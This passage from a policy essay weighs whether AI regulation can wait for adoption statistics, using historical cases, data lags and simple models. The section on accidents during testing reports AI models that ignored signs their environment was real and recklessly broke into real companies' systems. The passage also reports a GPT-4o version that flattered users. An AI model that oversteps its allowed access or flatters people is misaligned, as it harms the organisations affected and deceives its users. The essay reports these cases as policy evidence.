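The comparison also mixes different kinds of adoption. The 45% matches the tracker's figure for use of any kind, which includes people who use AI only at work. The figures for earlier technologies cover homes that had bought a computer, paid for a connection or had electric service. Some of the difference in speed arises because it takes much less to count as an AI user, since trying a free chatbot is enough.

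Comparing use at work avoids this problem, but the starting date still matters. By Esposito and Zhang's starting dates, generative AI reached 45% of workers in its seventh year, while computers took sixteen years. Bick, Blandin and Deming counted from each technology's first mass-market product and found, with data up to late 2024, that AI had spread at work only as fast as the PC. Measured from similar starting dates, AI has since moved ahead, reaching 45% about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, while computers reached 46% twelve years after IBM launched its PC in 1981.

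### Deployment and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the claim that AI is spreading at unprecedented speed. In a September 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology, they cite the little-used "thinking" models and argue that "deployment is not diffusion." They say what matters is how long people use AI and what they use it for.

Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, far sooner than Facebook, Netflix or Spotify. Social networks grow slowly at first because they are of little use until other people join. Netflix required a subscription and Spotify an invitation. Two months is also too short for anyone to have changed how they work. A year later ChatGPT had only about 200 million users, which they take as a sign that it had run out of curious early adopters.

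Later growth does not fit that reading well. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's compilation, cites OpenAI as reporting 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, double the number a year earlier. This is OpenAI's own count, reported second hand, but if it is roughly right, ChatGPT was still growing this fast long after the novelty had worn off.

Their point about depth has held up better. After two years of rapid growth in users, people used AI in only 6.3% of working hours. Much of the use is also modest. In a Census Bureau household survey from June 2025, 35% of respondents said someone at home had used AI to search for information, but only 4.5% reported using it instead of hiring a person, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026).

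AI use is growing faster in some kinds of work than national averages show, and programming is the usual example. Bick and colleagues found that computer-related, business and finance occupations were among those with the highest adoption, although no single task in them passed 70%. Adoption may also be rising in research. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, the share of scientists' work hours assisted by AI rose from 3.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 10.1% a year later. The share had been 12.7% the quarter before, so the sample is probably small and the size of the increase uncertain.

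Revenue has also grown faster than most forecasters expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Customers who spend this much are not just trying out the products. But a small number of heavy users could account for much of the money, so revenue can rise quickly while most firms change little.

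Many firms use AI only lightly, partly because of habit and regulation, but hesitation can also be rational. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a small pilot or wait. In the model, full deployment costs a large sum that the firm cannot recover, and the installed system benefits from only a fraction of later improvements in AI.

Suppose that fraction is 30%, and there is an 80% chance that deploying later will be profitable. If deployment teaches the firm nothing extra, each additional unit of expected progress adds 0.8 units to the value of waiting and 0.3 to the value of deploying now. Good news about future models then makes the firm less willing to commit today, though it can learn from a pilot in the meantime. Tewari, a venture investor, does not test this theory on data. If it is right, AI can progress quickly for years while firms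 make only shallow use of it. Many firms might then commit at about the same time, and an adoption trigger would give little warning.

### Effects on jobs so far

Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years. They expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment in the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that in the survey that ended in February 2026, 95.7% of the answers were "no change", 2.3% were an increase and 2.0% were a decrease. The figures were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. The question would not capture a firm that had stopped hiring graduates but would have had the same total headcount without AI.

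The best-known evidence of harm concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen compared employment in jobs with different exposure to AI. As Esposito and Zhang summarise the study, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to others. The fall was concentrated where AI automates work rather than helping people do it. The research firm Revelio Labs repeated the design with data from professional profiles and put the gap at 20% for the youngest workers by August 2026, and at 7% for workers of all ages. A relative fall does not prove that AI was the cause, because a slump in technology hiring, for example, could have hit the same occupations.

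In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Danish administrative records and ruled out any change in earnings or recorded hours larger than 2% two years after adoption. That is strong evidence against a large early effect on the average worker. It doesn't directly contradict the American results, since losses among people in their early twenties might not show up in an average.

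Esposito and Zhang used official data on jobs gained and lost at American workplaces in 72 industries, from the end of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026, to check whether industries more exposed to language models had done worse. Employment at existing workplaces fell everywhere, as it usually does, and new workplaces more than made up for it. Each standard deviation of exposure went with an extra loss of 1.1% of 2019 employment at existing workplaces, with a standard error of 1.9 points, so the true figure could be zero, a small gain or a loss of almost 5%.

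Their model shows why this result is largely inconclusive. If AI's efficiency gain had arrived all at once, paid hours would have fallen by about 4.6%, which the data rule out. If the same gain spreads over seven years, roughly the observed pace, hours fall by at most 0.23%, which is too little to distinguish from no effect in payroll statistics.

The losses among young workers may be real but too small to show up in these data. Suppose, for illustration, that people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations make up 2% of an industry's workforce. A 16% fall in their employment would reduce the industry's total by about 0.3%, far less than the standard error. Records by age and occupation would therefore show such losses well before industry totals did.

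Some evidence suggests that AI is creating new work. Two studies that Esposito and Zhang cite found that generative AI had increased the formation of new firms by more than 10% and by about 20% in the industries where it helps founders most. A third, covering nearly all American job advertisements up to March 2025, found that postings for routine jobs fell by 13% after ChatGPT's release, while postings for analytical, technical and creative jobs rose by 20%. Job advertisements and business registrations respond early, but many never lead to a job.

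### How late the figures arrive

A government can act only on published figures, and publication delays range from less than three weeks to almost two years. Each delay in the table starts at the end of the period the figures cover.

| Series | Period covered | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census firm survey, main AI question | Two weeks to 4 October 2026 | 22 October 2026 | 18 days |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming's tracker | May 2026 | 4 August 2026 | Over two months |
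| Census firm survey, detailed AI questions | November 2025 to February 2026 | 7 May 2026 | Three months |
| Job gains and losses at workplaces | First quarter of 2026 | 28 October 2026 | Seven months |
| Census household survey on AI | June 2025 | April 2026 | Over nine months |
| Businesses without employees | 2024 | September 2026 | Over twenty months |
| Annual survey of the US economy | 2024 | 24 November 2026 | Almost 23 months |

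The date for the detailed questions comes from the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) of 7 May. The dates for the last two rows come from Newsroom America's listings of the bureau's releases.

The figure available soonest covers only a single yes-or-no question. Data on what AI does inside firms, or on what has happened to jobs, take months longer to appear. The share of workers using AI for their job rose by twelve percentage points between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, so the annual survey for 2024 describes an economy with much lower AI use.

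The best series on individual use also comes from a few researchers and has no fixed timetable. On 23 July 2026, the newest figure in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* was still for the first quarter, and the page gave no date for the next release. A law that relied on this series would need someone to guarantee its continued publication.

Delays in recording new work can also make a fall in work look deeper and longer than it is. Lost jobs disappear from payrolls at once, but new work often begins with founders and freelancers, who appear on no payroll. Esposito and Zhang simulated statistics that record new work one to three years late. A 0.23% dip in paid hours then looked like 0.6 to 1.0%, and the recovery appeared up to five years late. With such delays, an impact trigger tied to payroll data could go off too easily and stay on too long.

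## How much time is left once adoption is visible

A government can have adoption figures within weeks, but it still has to decide what to do, write a rule and get people to follow it. In the five American cases below, a binding national rule came between eight months and almost sixty years after the first clear evidence of danger. An adoption trigger can prevent harm only if the resulting rule takes effect before adoption reaches a harmful level.

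| Case | First use | First clear evidence of harm | First binding national rule | What the delay cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1807 | 1816 | 1838 (ineffective), then 1852 | Part of an estimated 3,270 deaths by 1848 |
| Car design | 1890s | 1900s | 1966 | Probably tens of thousands of deaths |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine | September 1937 | October 1937 | June 1938 | Little, since most of the 100 or more deaths came before anyone could have legislated |
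| Atomic energy | 1942 | August 1945 | August 1946 | None known from civilian use |
| Recombinant DNA research | 1972 | None, but scientists gave a warning in 1974 | 1976 | None known |

### Rules that followed harm

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat came nine years later. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, a panel in Philadelphia recommended in 1817 testing boilers and fitting them with two safety valves, one of them locked to prevent tampering. The state legislature ignored the recommendations. Several Western states later passed inspection laws, but these applied only to travel within each state. Congress debated the problem after an explosion in New York Harbor in 1824, and again after one at Memphis in 1830 killed perhaps sixty people. It finally passed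 a law in 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) finds that that law had no measurable effect on explosions. It explains that inspectors lived on a $5 fee from the boat's owner and had no criteria to apply. A second law, in 1852, set up a federal inspection service and required yearly pressure tests and a locked safety valve, which the Philadelphia panel had recommended 35 years earlier.

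Boiler explosions killed an estimated 3,270 Americans between 1816 and 1848, but an earlier law would not have saved all of them. On the western rivers, explosions per mile travelled were falling long before Congress acted, as builders and crews improved their methods. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward to estimate the explosion rate without the 1852 law. Multiplying their projected rates by their traffic estimates gives about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, but fewer than 50 occurred. Other changes may explain some of the difference, such as a new pump that kept boilers full while a boat was docked.

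Cars took even longer. Collingridge thought the car was still easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee its effects on air quality. But it was already clear that cars killed people. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) gives 751 American road deaths in 1908, up from 36 in 1900.

For the next half-century, safety campaigns concentrated on roads and drivers. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) recounts that Ford sold a car with many safety features in 1956, and that the industry stopped advertising safety when the car sold badly. So manufacturers knew how to build safer cars at least ten years before Congress made them do it. Senate hearings began in March 1965, and President Johnson sent Congress his proposals on 2 March 1966. Soon afterwards, the press revealed that investigators working for General Motors had been trying to discredit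 Ralph Nader, the industry's best-known critic. The vehicle safety bill passed both chambers without a vote against it, and Johnson signed it on 9 September.

*50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, from the American road safety agency NHTSA, estimates that federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. That averages about 16,500 a year, but the figure for 2019 was 40,000, so the early years must have been well below the average. Even at 2,000 lives a year, a ten-year delay would have meant 20,000 more deaths. As a rough check, deaths per mile fell by 8% between 1957 and 1967 and by 39% in the following decade, according to figures that Langlois and colleagues reproduce, although higher fuel prices and lower speed limits also helped in the 1970s.

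The medicine in the table shows how fast a legislature can move. In September 1937 an American company began selling the drug sulfanilamide dissolved in a poisonous solvent, without having tested the mixture. Doctors reported the first deaths in October, and more than 100 people died. By the following June, Congress had passed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

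By 1937, a bill to reform drug law had been before Congress for four years, and in 1838 the Senate had passed a steamboat bill three months before the *Moselle* exploded. Once a disaster or scandal had got Congress's attention, the remaining steps took weeks or months. Most of the delay in these cases was the years before the people with power to act decided to use it, and an adoption figure might not have changed their minds any sooner than the deaths did.

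### Rules that came before wide use

Physicists achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in December 1942. The Atomic Energy Act became law in August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and gave the federal government a monopoly on the materials that fuel reactors and bombs. The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened at the end of 1957, so Congress had rules in place eleven years before there was a civilian industry to regulate.

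This case is unusual because the government had developed the technology itself and nobody needed convincing that it was dangerous. The Act came before wide use but after the harm. Two bombs had killed well over 100,000 people before any private firm was using atomic energy.

Recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, is a better example of acting on a possibility. Researchers first made recombinant DNA in 1972. In July 1974 leading scientists published a letter asking colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines. The first medicine made with the technique, human insulin, went on sale in the early 1980s.

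The rule came just under two years after the warning and required no new legislation. The institutes could act quickly because they already paid for most of the research and could attach conditions to the money. Those conditions did not bind companies, which followed the guidelines voluntarily. No serious accident followed, and the institutes began relaxing the guidelines in 1979. Nobody can tell how much the lack of accidents was due to the guidelines and how much to the risk having been small.

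### The EU AI Act

The most relevant modern case is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the Act's current implementation dates from February 2025 onwards.

| Date | Step | Time since proposal |
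|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans apply | 3 years 9 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for new general-purpose models apply | 4 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2027 | The same rules apply to models released before August 2025 | 6 years 3 months |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply, for example in hiring | 6 years 7 months |
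| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products apply | 7 years 3 months |

The "digital omnibus" on AI, a set of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moved the last two dates. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, writes that the Act's application was delayed partly because technical standards were late and governments had not yet named the authorities to enforce it. For high-risk systems, more than half of the response time now falls after the Act became law.

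The omnibus passed quickly. It took effect on 27 July 2026, a little over eight months after the proposal, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to the scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which users had prompted around the turn of the year to undress people in photographs. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal.

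Lawmakers managed this by adding a clause to a bill already in progress. The Commission's review of the list of banned practices, published on 22 May, identified the gap about two weeks after negotiators had agreed to close it. In this case, the public scandal revealed the gap sooner than official monitoring did.

### The arithmetic of waiting

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users join. The simplest curve with this shape is the logistic:

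share of eventual users = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here *t* is the date, *m* is the date when half of the eventual users have adopted, and *k* sets the speed. By this formula, a share *p* arrives ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*k* years after *m*. Adoption is at 10% when *t* is 2.2/*k* years before *m*, and at 90% when *t* is 2.2/*k* years after *m*. The time from 10% to 90% is a common measure of how long a technology takes to spread, and the time from 10% to 50% is exactly half of that.

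Suppose an adoption trigger goes off at 10% and serious effects begin at 50%. Waiting for the trigger then works only if:

half the 10-to-90 span > publication delay + response time

If the publication delay is one year and the response time is four years, the government needs five years. With a technology whose span is 30 years, it has fifteen years, ten more than it needs. With a six-year span, it has only three, so the rule arrives two years too late. The break-even span is ten years. These numbers are illustrative, and the next table varies two of them while keeping the publication delay at one year. Negative numbers in the table mean the rule comes too late.

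| 10-to-90 span | Years to spare, one-year response | Four-year response | Seven-year response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| 15 years | 5.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 years | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 6 years | 1 | −2 | −5 |

The EU needs roughly seven years for its high-risk rules and needed about one year for the ban on sexual images. If regulation took as long as the first steamboat law, which came 22 years after the first deadly explosion, the break-even span would be 46 years.

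The result depends just as much on where the trigger and the harm fall on the curve. The table below still assumes a total of five years for publication and response.

| Trigger at | Serious effects at | Warning time on a ten-year span | Break-even span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 10.5 years | 4.8 years |
| 5% | 50% | 6.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 10% | 50% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 20% | 50% | 3.2 years | 15.8 years |
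| 10% | 25% | 2.5 years | 20 years |

Setting the trigger at 1% instead of 10% doubles the warning time. It also produces more false alarms, because many products reach 1% of their possible users and go no further.

A harder problem is that the percentages refer to eventual users, and nobody knows in advance how many there will be. If only 40% of firms will ever use AI, a trigger set at 10% of all firms goes off when a quarter of the eventual users have already adopted it. The time left until half of them have adopted it is then a quarter of the span instead of half.

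Still, US Census Bureau data on firms give a rough estimate of AI's span. If every firm eventually uses AI, the rise from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 implies a span of about nine years, as does the rise from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 under the bureau's newer wording. A nine-year span gives four and a half years of warning. A government that needed four years to respond would be about six months late if the figures took a year to appear, and about five months early if they took 18 days, as they do for the bureau's main AI question. But the last five months of data under the newer wording, taken alone, imply a span of only six or seven years, which would leave too little time even with an 18-day delay.

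Official statistics also lag adoption by longer than their release dates suggest, because a statistics office can only count what it has a category for. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) note in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that it took years for GDP calculations to include electric vehicles accurately.

Individual use fits the curve badly. Almost no American workers used generative AI for their job before ChatGPT's release, and 33% did 21 months after it, which implies a span of five years at most. Over the next 21 months the share rose only to 45%, which implies a span of about fifteen years. The two figures still differ, at about three and nine years, if we assume that only 60% of workers will ever use AI. An official who fitted a curve in 2024 would have badly underestimated the time left before most workers used AI.

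### New capabilities for existing users

The calculation assumes each technology starts with no users, which was realistic for electric motors. But AI developers can add a new capability to a product that hundreds of millions of people already use. Historical lags may therefore apply to people's first adoption of AI but not to the capabilities it gains a year later.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with the dial-up internet of the 1990s, when people waited for prices to fall and often practised at work or at a friend's house before they paid for a connection. They agree that this buffer has gone, but conclude that its loss has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, because learning and reorganisation still take time.

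Their own example, the sharp rise in use of ChatGPT's "thinking" models after the default changed, fits both views. In the calculation's terms, use can stay below 1% for months and then pass 10% and 50% on the same day, leaving no warning time.

How much time is left once adoption is visible depends on the kind of harm. Job losses that depend on reorganisation should still come slowly, because an employer such as a law firm takes time to reorganise even if its chatbot improves overnight. But harm that comes directly from a model's behaviour can arrive as soon as the model is updated. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and everyone who used the default model in ChatGPT was exposed to it within days.

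OpenAI also withdrew that version within days. A company that hosts a model can correct it for every user at once, whereas American car standards applied only to new cars, and old ones stayed on the road for years. Open-weight models lack this advantage because nobody can recall them. The advantage is limited even for hosted models. Bengio and colleagues warn that fixing a problem after deployment disrupts users' operations, and that current measures for doing so have limited effect.

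### When harm does not follow the curve

The assumption that serious effects begin at 50% is the weakest part of the calculation. In 1900, the United States had 8,000 registered motor vehicles, and 36 people died in traffic. Sulfanilamide killed people within weeks of going on sale. Some AI harms may need even fewer users, and no adoption span is long enough to leave time to respond to such harms.

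Harm can also grow much more slowly than use. Traffic on the western rivers grew about forty-fold between 1825 and 1852, by Langlois and colleagues' estimates, while boiler explosions rose from about four a year to about sixteen. A regulator who expected explosions to keep pace with traffic would have predicted about 160 a year. Recombinant DNA techniques also spread through laboratories worldwide without the disaster their inventors had feared.

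An adoption trigger measures how many people a harm could reach. That number may be only weakly related to the danger, except for harms that require wide use, such as mass unemployment.

### Why late rules are harder to impose

Waiting can also lengthen the response time, because the technology becomes entrenched, as Collingridge described. The more valuable a technology is, the more reason its users have to resist restrictions. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI able to replace most human labour would be worth so much that governments would struggle to restrict it for long. They cite the Industrial Revolution, when England banned the export of key machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

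The English bans failed mainly because other countries wanted the machines, so they are better evidence about leaks across borders than about dependence at home. AI rules that rely on controlling computing power have the same problem, and delay makes it worse. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from image recognition that the efficiency of AI software doubled every nine to sixteen months. At those rates, the computing power needed for a given capability would fall 8- to 40-fold during a four-year response. A rule that initially needed to cover a handful of developers might need to cover hundreds by the time it took effect.

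American car safety is evidence against a strong version of the argument. By 1966 the country had built its cities and economy around the car, and the industry was among the most powerful in the world. Congress still imposed design standards without a single vote against them. Steamboat owners on the western rivers supported parts of the 1852 law because they wanted the government to pay for inspections, but in return they got Congress to remove an 1838 rule that treated any explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence.

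Both laws made a technology safer without limiting how much people used it. Dependence is probably a much greater obstacle to a rule that would take away a popular product or slow its growth. A government that might need such a rule has more reason to act before adoption is widespread.

### Powers prepared in advance

Supporters of waiting can reply that a legislature could shorten the response time by writing the rule in advance and authorizing an agency to apply it. In the calculation, cutting the response time from four years to one reduces the break-even span from ten years to four, which is short enough for most of the estimates above.

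The American drug law of 1938 is a good example. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, used the agency's powers under that law to keep asking for better evidence of safety. West Germany had no comparable approval system. By the time the manufacturer withdrew the drug there in November 1961, it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around the world. The United States had few cases, mostly from samples the company had given to doctors.

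Having the legal powers ready shortens only part of the response, however. In the EU, the AI Act took three years and three months from proposal to law, and the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will take another three years and four months to apply. If another government had the law ready but needed as long as the EU to put it into practice, its break-even span would still be almost nine years with a one-year publication delay. To respond faster, it would need the technical standards, inspectors and reporting systems in place before the trigger was met.

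The EU's record on setting up market surveillance and incident reporting for AI is poor so far. Member states had to name their market surveillance authorities by August 2025, but Future of Privacy Forum reports that a year later only a few had notified the Commission of their official contact points. The Commission was also due to publish guidance on reporting serious AI incidents by August 2025. It released a draft that September but had not published the final version by the following summer. An impact trigger based on recorded incidents would depend on this reporting.

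## Harms that can arrive before wide adoption

Even a law prepared in advance needs a signal that comes before the harm, and for some harms adoption figures cannot provide one.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan apply the argument from slow diffusion to jobs but not to misuse, where the question is whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They write that an attacker does not have to go through slow organisational adoption to cause harm.

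| Who has to use the capability | Example | What has to happen before the harm | What adoption surveys show beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people or firms | Mass job losses | Employers buy products and reorganise work | Rising use, probably for years |
| A few people | A cyberattack or a biological attack | One group gets access, along with anything else the attack needs | Almost nothing |
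| Nobody outside the developer | An accident during testing, or misuse by an employee | The developer builds the model and runs it | Nothing |

Some harms fall between the first two rows. A chatbot that reinforces a user's delusions can hurt the first person who talks to it, but the number of victims grows with the number of users.

The chance of an attack also depends on how many people have access. Suppose each person who can use a dangerous capability has an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of carrying out a serious attack with it. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then about 1% if 10,000 people have access and about 63% if a million do. A million people is about 0.1% of ChatGPT's reported weekly users, so an attack could become likely while adoption was still far too low to set off an adoption trigger.

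### Accidents during testing

In 2026, AI models from several developers entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

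Customers were not involved in the tests, so even a perfect record of customer use would have given no warning. A capability trigger might also have come too late, because the test meant to measure the danger caused the incident. A rule to prevent this kind of accident would have to cover the tests themselves, for example by requiring someone to check that the test system has no route to the internet.

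Deliberate misuse inside a developer would be just as hard to see from outside, because an employee or intruder could use an unreleased model without appearing in any adoption statistics. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that both companies were strengthening safeguards on their internal as well as their commercial models to prevent the models from helping to develop attacks on widely used encryption.

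### Faster research inside one developer

AI can also make other harms arrive sooner if developers use it to build better AI, and this too can happen entirely inside a company. From August to October 2026, METR investigated how far this was happening at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews.

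METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

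The estimate depends heavily on how METR analyses the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be weak evidence about messier work.

How much of the acceleration comes from AI is less certain still. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. He uses a model in which:

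rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles its research compute, progress doubles. The extra labour alone would raise it by 46%, and the extra compute alone by 37%. Once Tadepalli includes growth in research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Part of this disagreement is about definitions, since the company may have bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. The disagreement still matters for policy, because a limit on research compute would slow progress more if compute accounts for much of the acceleration.

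A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger gain in researchers' productivity, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through both more training compute and better algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

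Anthropic employees have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, close to Cotra's figure. But such reports can be badly wrong. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

Outsiders could not easily have detected this acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of public models are consistent with a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration shows clearly only when unreleased models are included. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. None was public by 5 December, when the oldest was at least three months old. The newest scored well above Anthropic's best released model.

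METR had unusual access, but Anthropic decided what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers cannot check the strongest part of the case. Anthropic has since proposed a partial remedy. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations the kind of access its own risk assessors have.

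Faster research shortens the time outsiders have to prepare for the capabilities that follow, although it is not itself a harm. The adoption lags of earlier technologies do not indicate how much time remains.

### What attackers have done so far

Attackers have so far exploited few of the software flaws recorded in 2026. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Defenders may be finding many of the new flaws, and many may be of little use to attackers.

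If the number of known flaws doubles and the share exploited stays stable, the number exploited also doubles, from roughly 700 out of 50,000 to 1,400 out of 100,000. Google's much smaller count of exploited flaws also rose, with a monthly average about two-thirds higher in the first eight months of 2026 than in 2025. So exploitation has increased, but only about as fast as discovery. Neither count measures damage, which can be large even from a single exploited flaw in software that thousands of organisations run.

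Biological attacks need more than a capable model. Kapoor and Narayanan list materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how that people do not get from written instructions. Suppose an attack takes four independent steps, and an attacker has a one-in-five chance of completing the step that AI helps with and a one-in-ten chance at each of the other three. The overall chance is 1 in 5,000. If AI makes its own step certain to succeed, the chance rises only to 1 in 1,000. If suppliers then screen their customers well enough to halve the chance at one of the other steps, it falls to 1 in 2,000. (These numbers are invented.)

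The calculation is less reassuring if AI helps with several steps, for instance by coaching a beginner through practical problems. Doubling the chance of success at each of the other three steps would multiply the overall chance by eight. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Being unable to rule this out is weaker evidence than a demonstration that novices had succeeded. But adoption data would not settle the question either, since a single successful attempt would be a disaster.

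### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in a 2025 essay that governments should prepare for misuse during the "adaptation buffer", the period before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. She argued that trying to stop such capabilities from spreading was the wrong approach.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, explain that such a buffer eventually runs out as training costs fall. By one estimate, the computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

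If the cost of training a model with a given capability falls by a factor *f* each year, a developer with 1/*R* of the original budget has to wait:

years until affordable = ln(*R*) / ln(*f*)

Mosaic's figure corresponds to a factor of about 3.2 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) later estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

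| Budget compared with the first developer's | Wait if costs fall tenfold in two years | Wait if costs fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2 years | 1.3 years |
| One hundredth | 4 years | 2.6 years |
| One thousandth | 6 years | 3.9 years |

These waits apply to a group that trains its own model. Most attackers would find it easier to download one, and open-weight models are much closer to the frontier than the table suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan say publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They cite no measurement, but Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. Theft can shorten the delay further. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after the company released it to selected researchers.

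Open publication therefore reduces a small group's wait from years to months. A restriction that stops only one company from releasing a model lasts until somebody publishes an equivalent. Stopping everyone from publishing open weights as well could delay small groups by years, but it would need the cooperation of China and other governments whose companies publish such models.

The buffer also starts before the public can see it, when a developer builds the first model with the capability. If the developer keeps the capability secret, defenders elsewhere lose that part of the buffer. Project Glasswing avoided some of this loss by giving a group of defenders the model before its general release.

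METR's findings could mean a longer or a shorter buffer. If only the leading developer speeds up, its rivals fall further behind and the buffer grows. But if followers use similar tools and also double their pace, they cover a six-month gap in three months. METR's main estimate covers one company, so it doesn't establish which is happening.

### Defences also take time to spread

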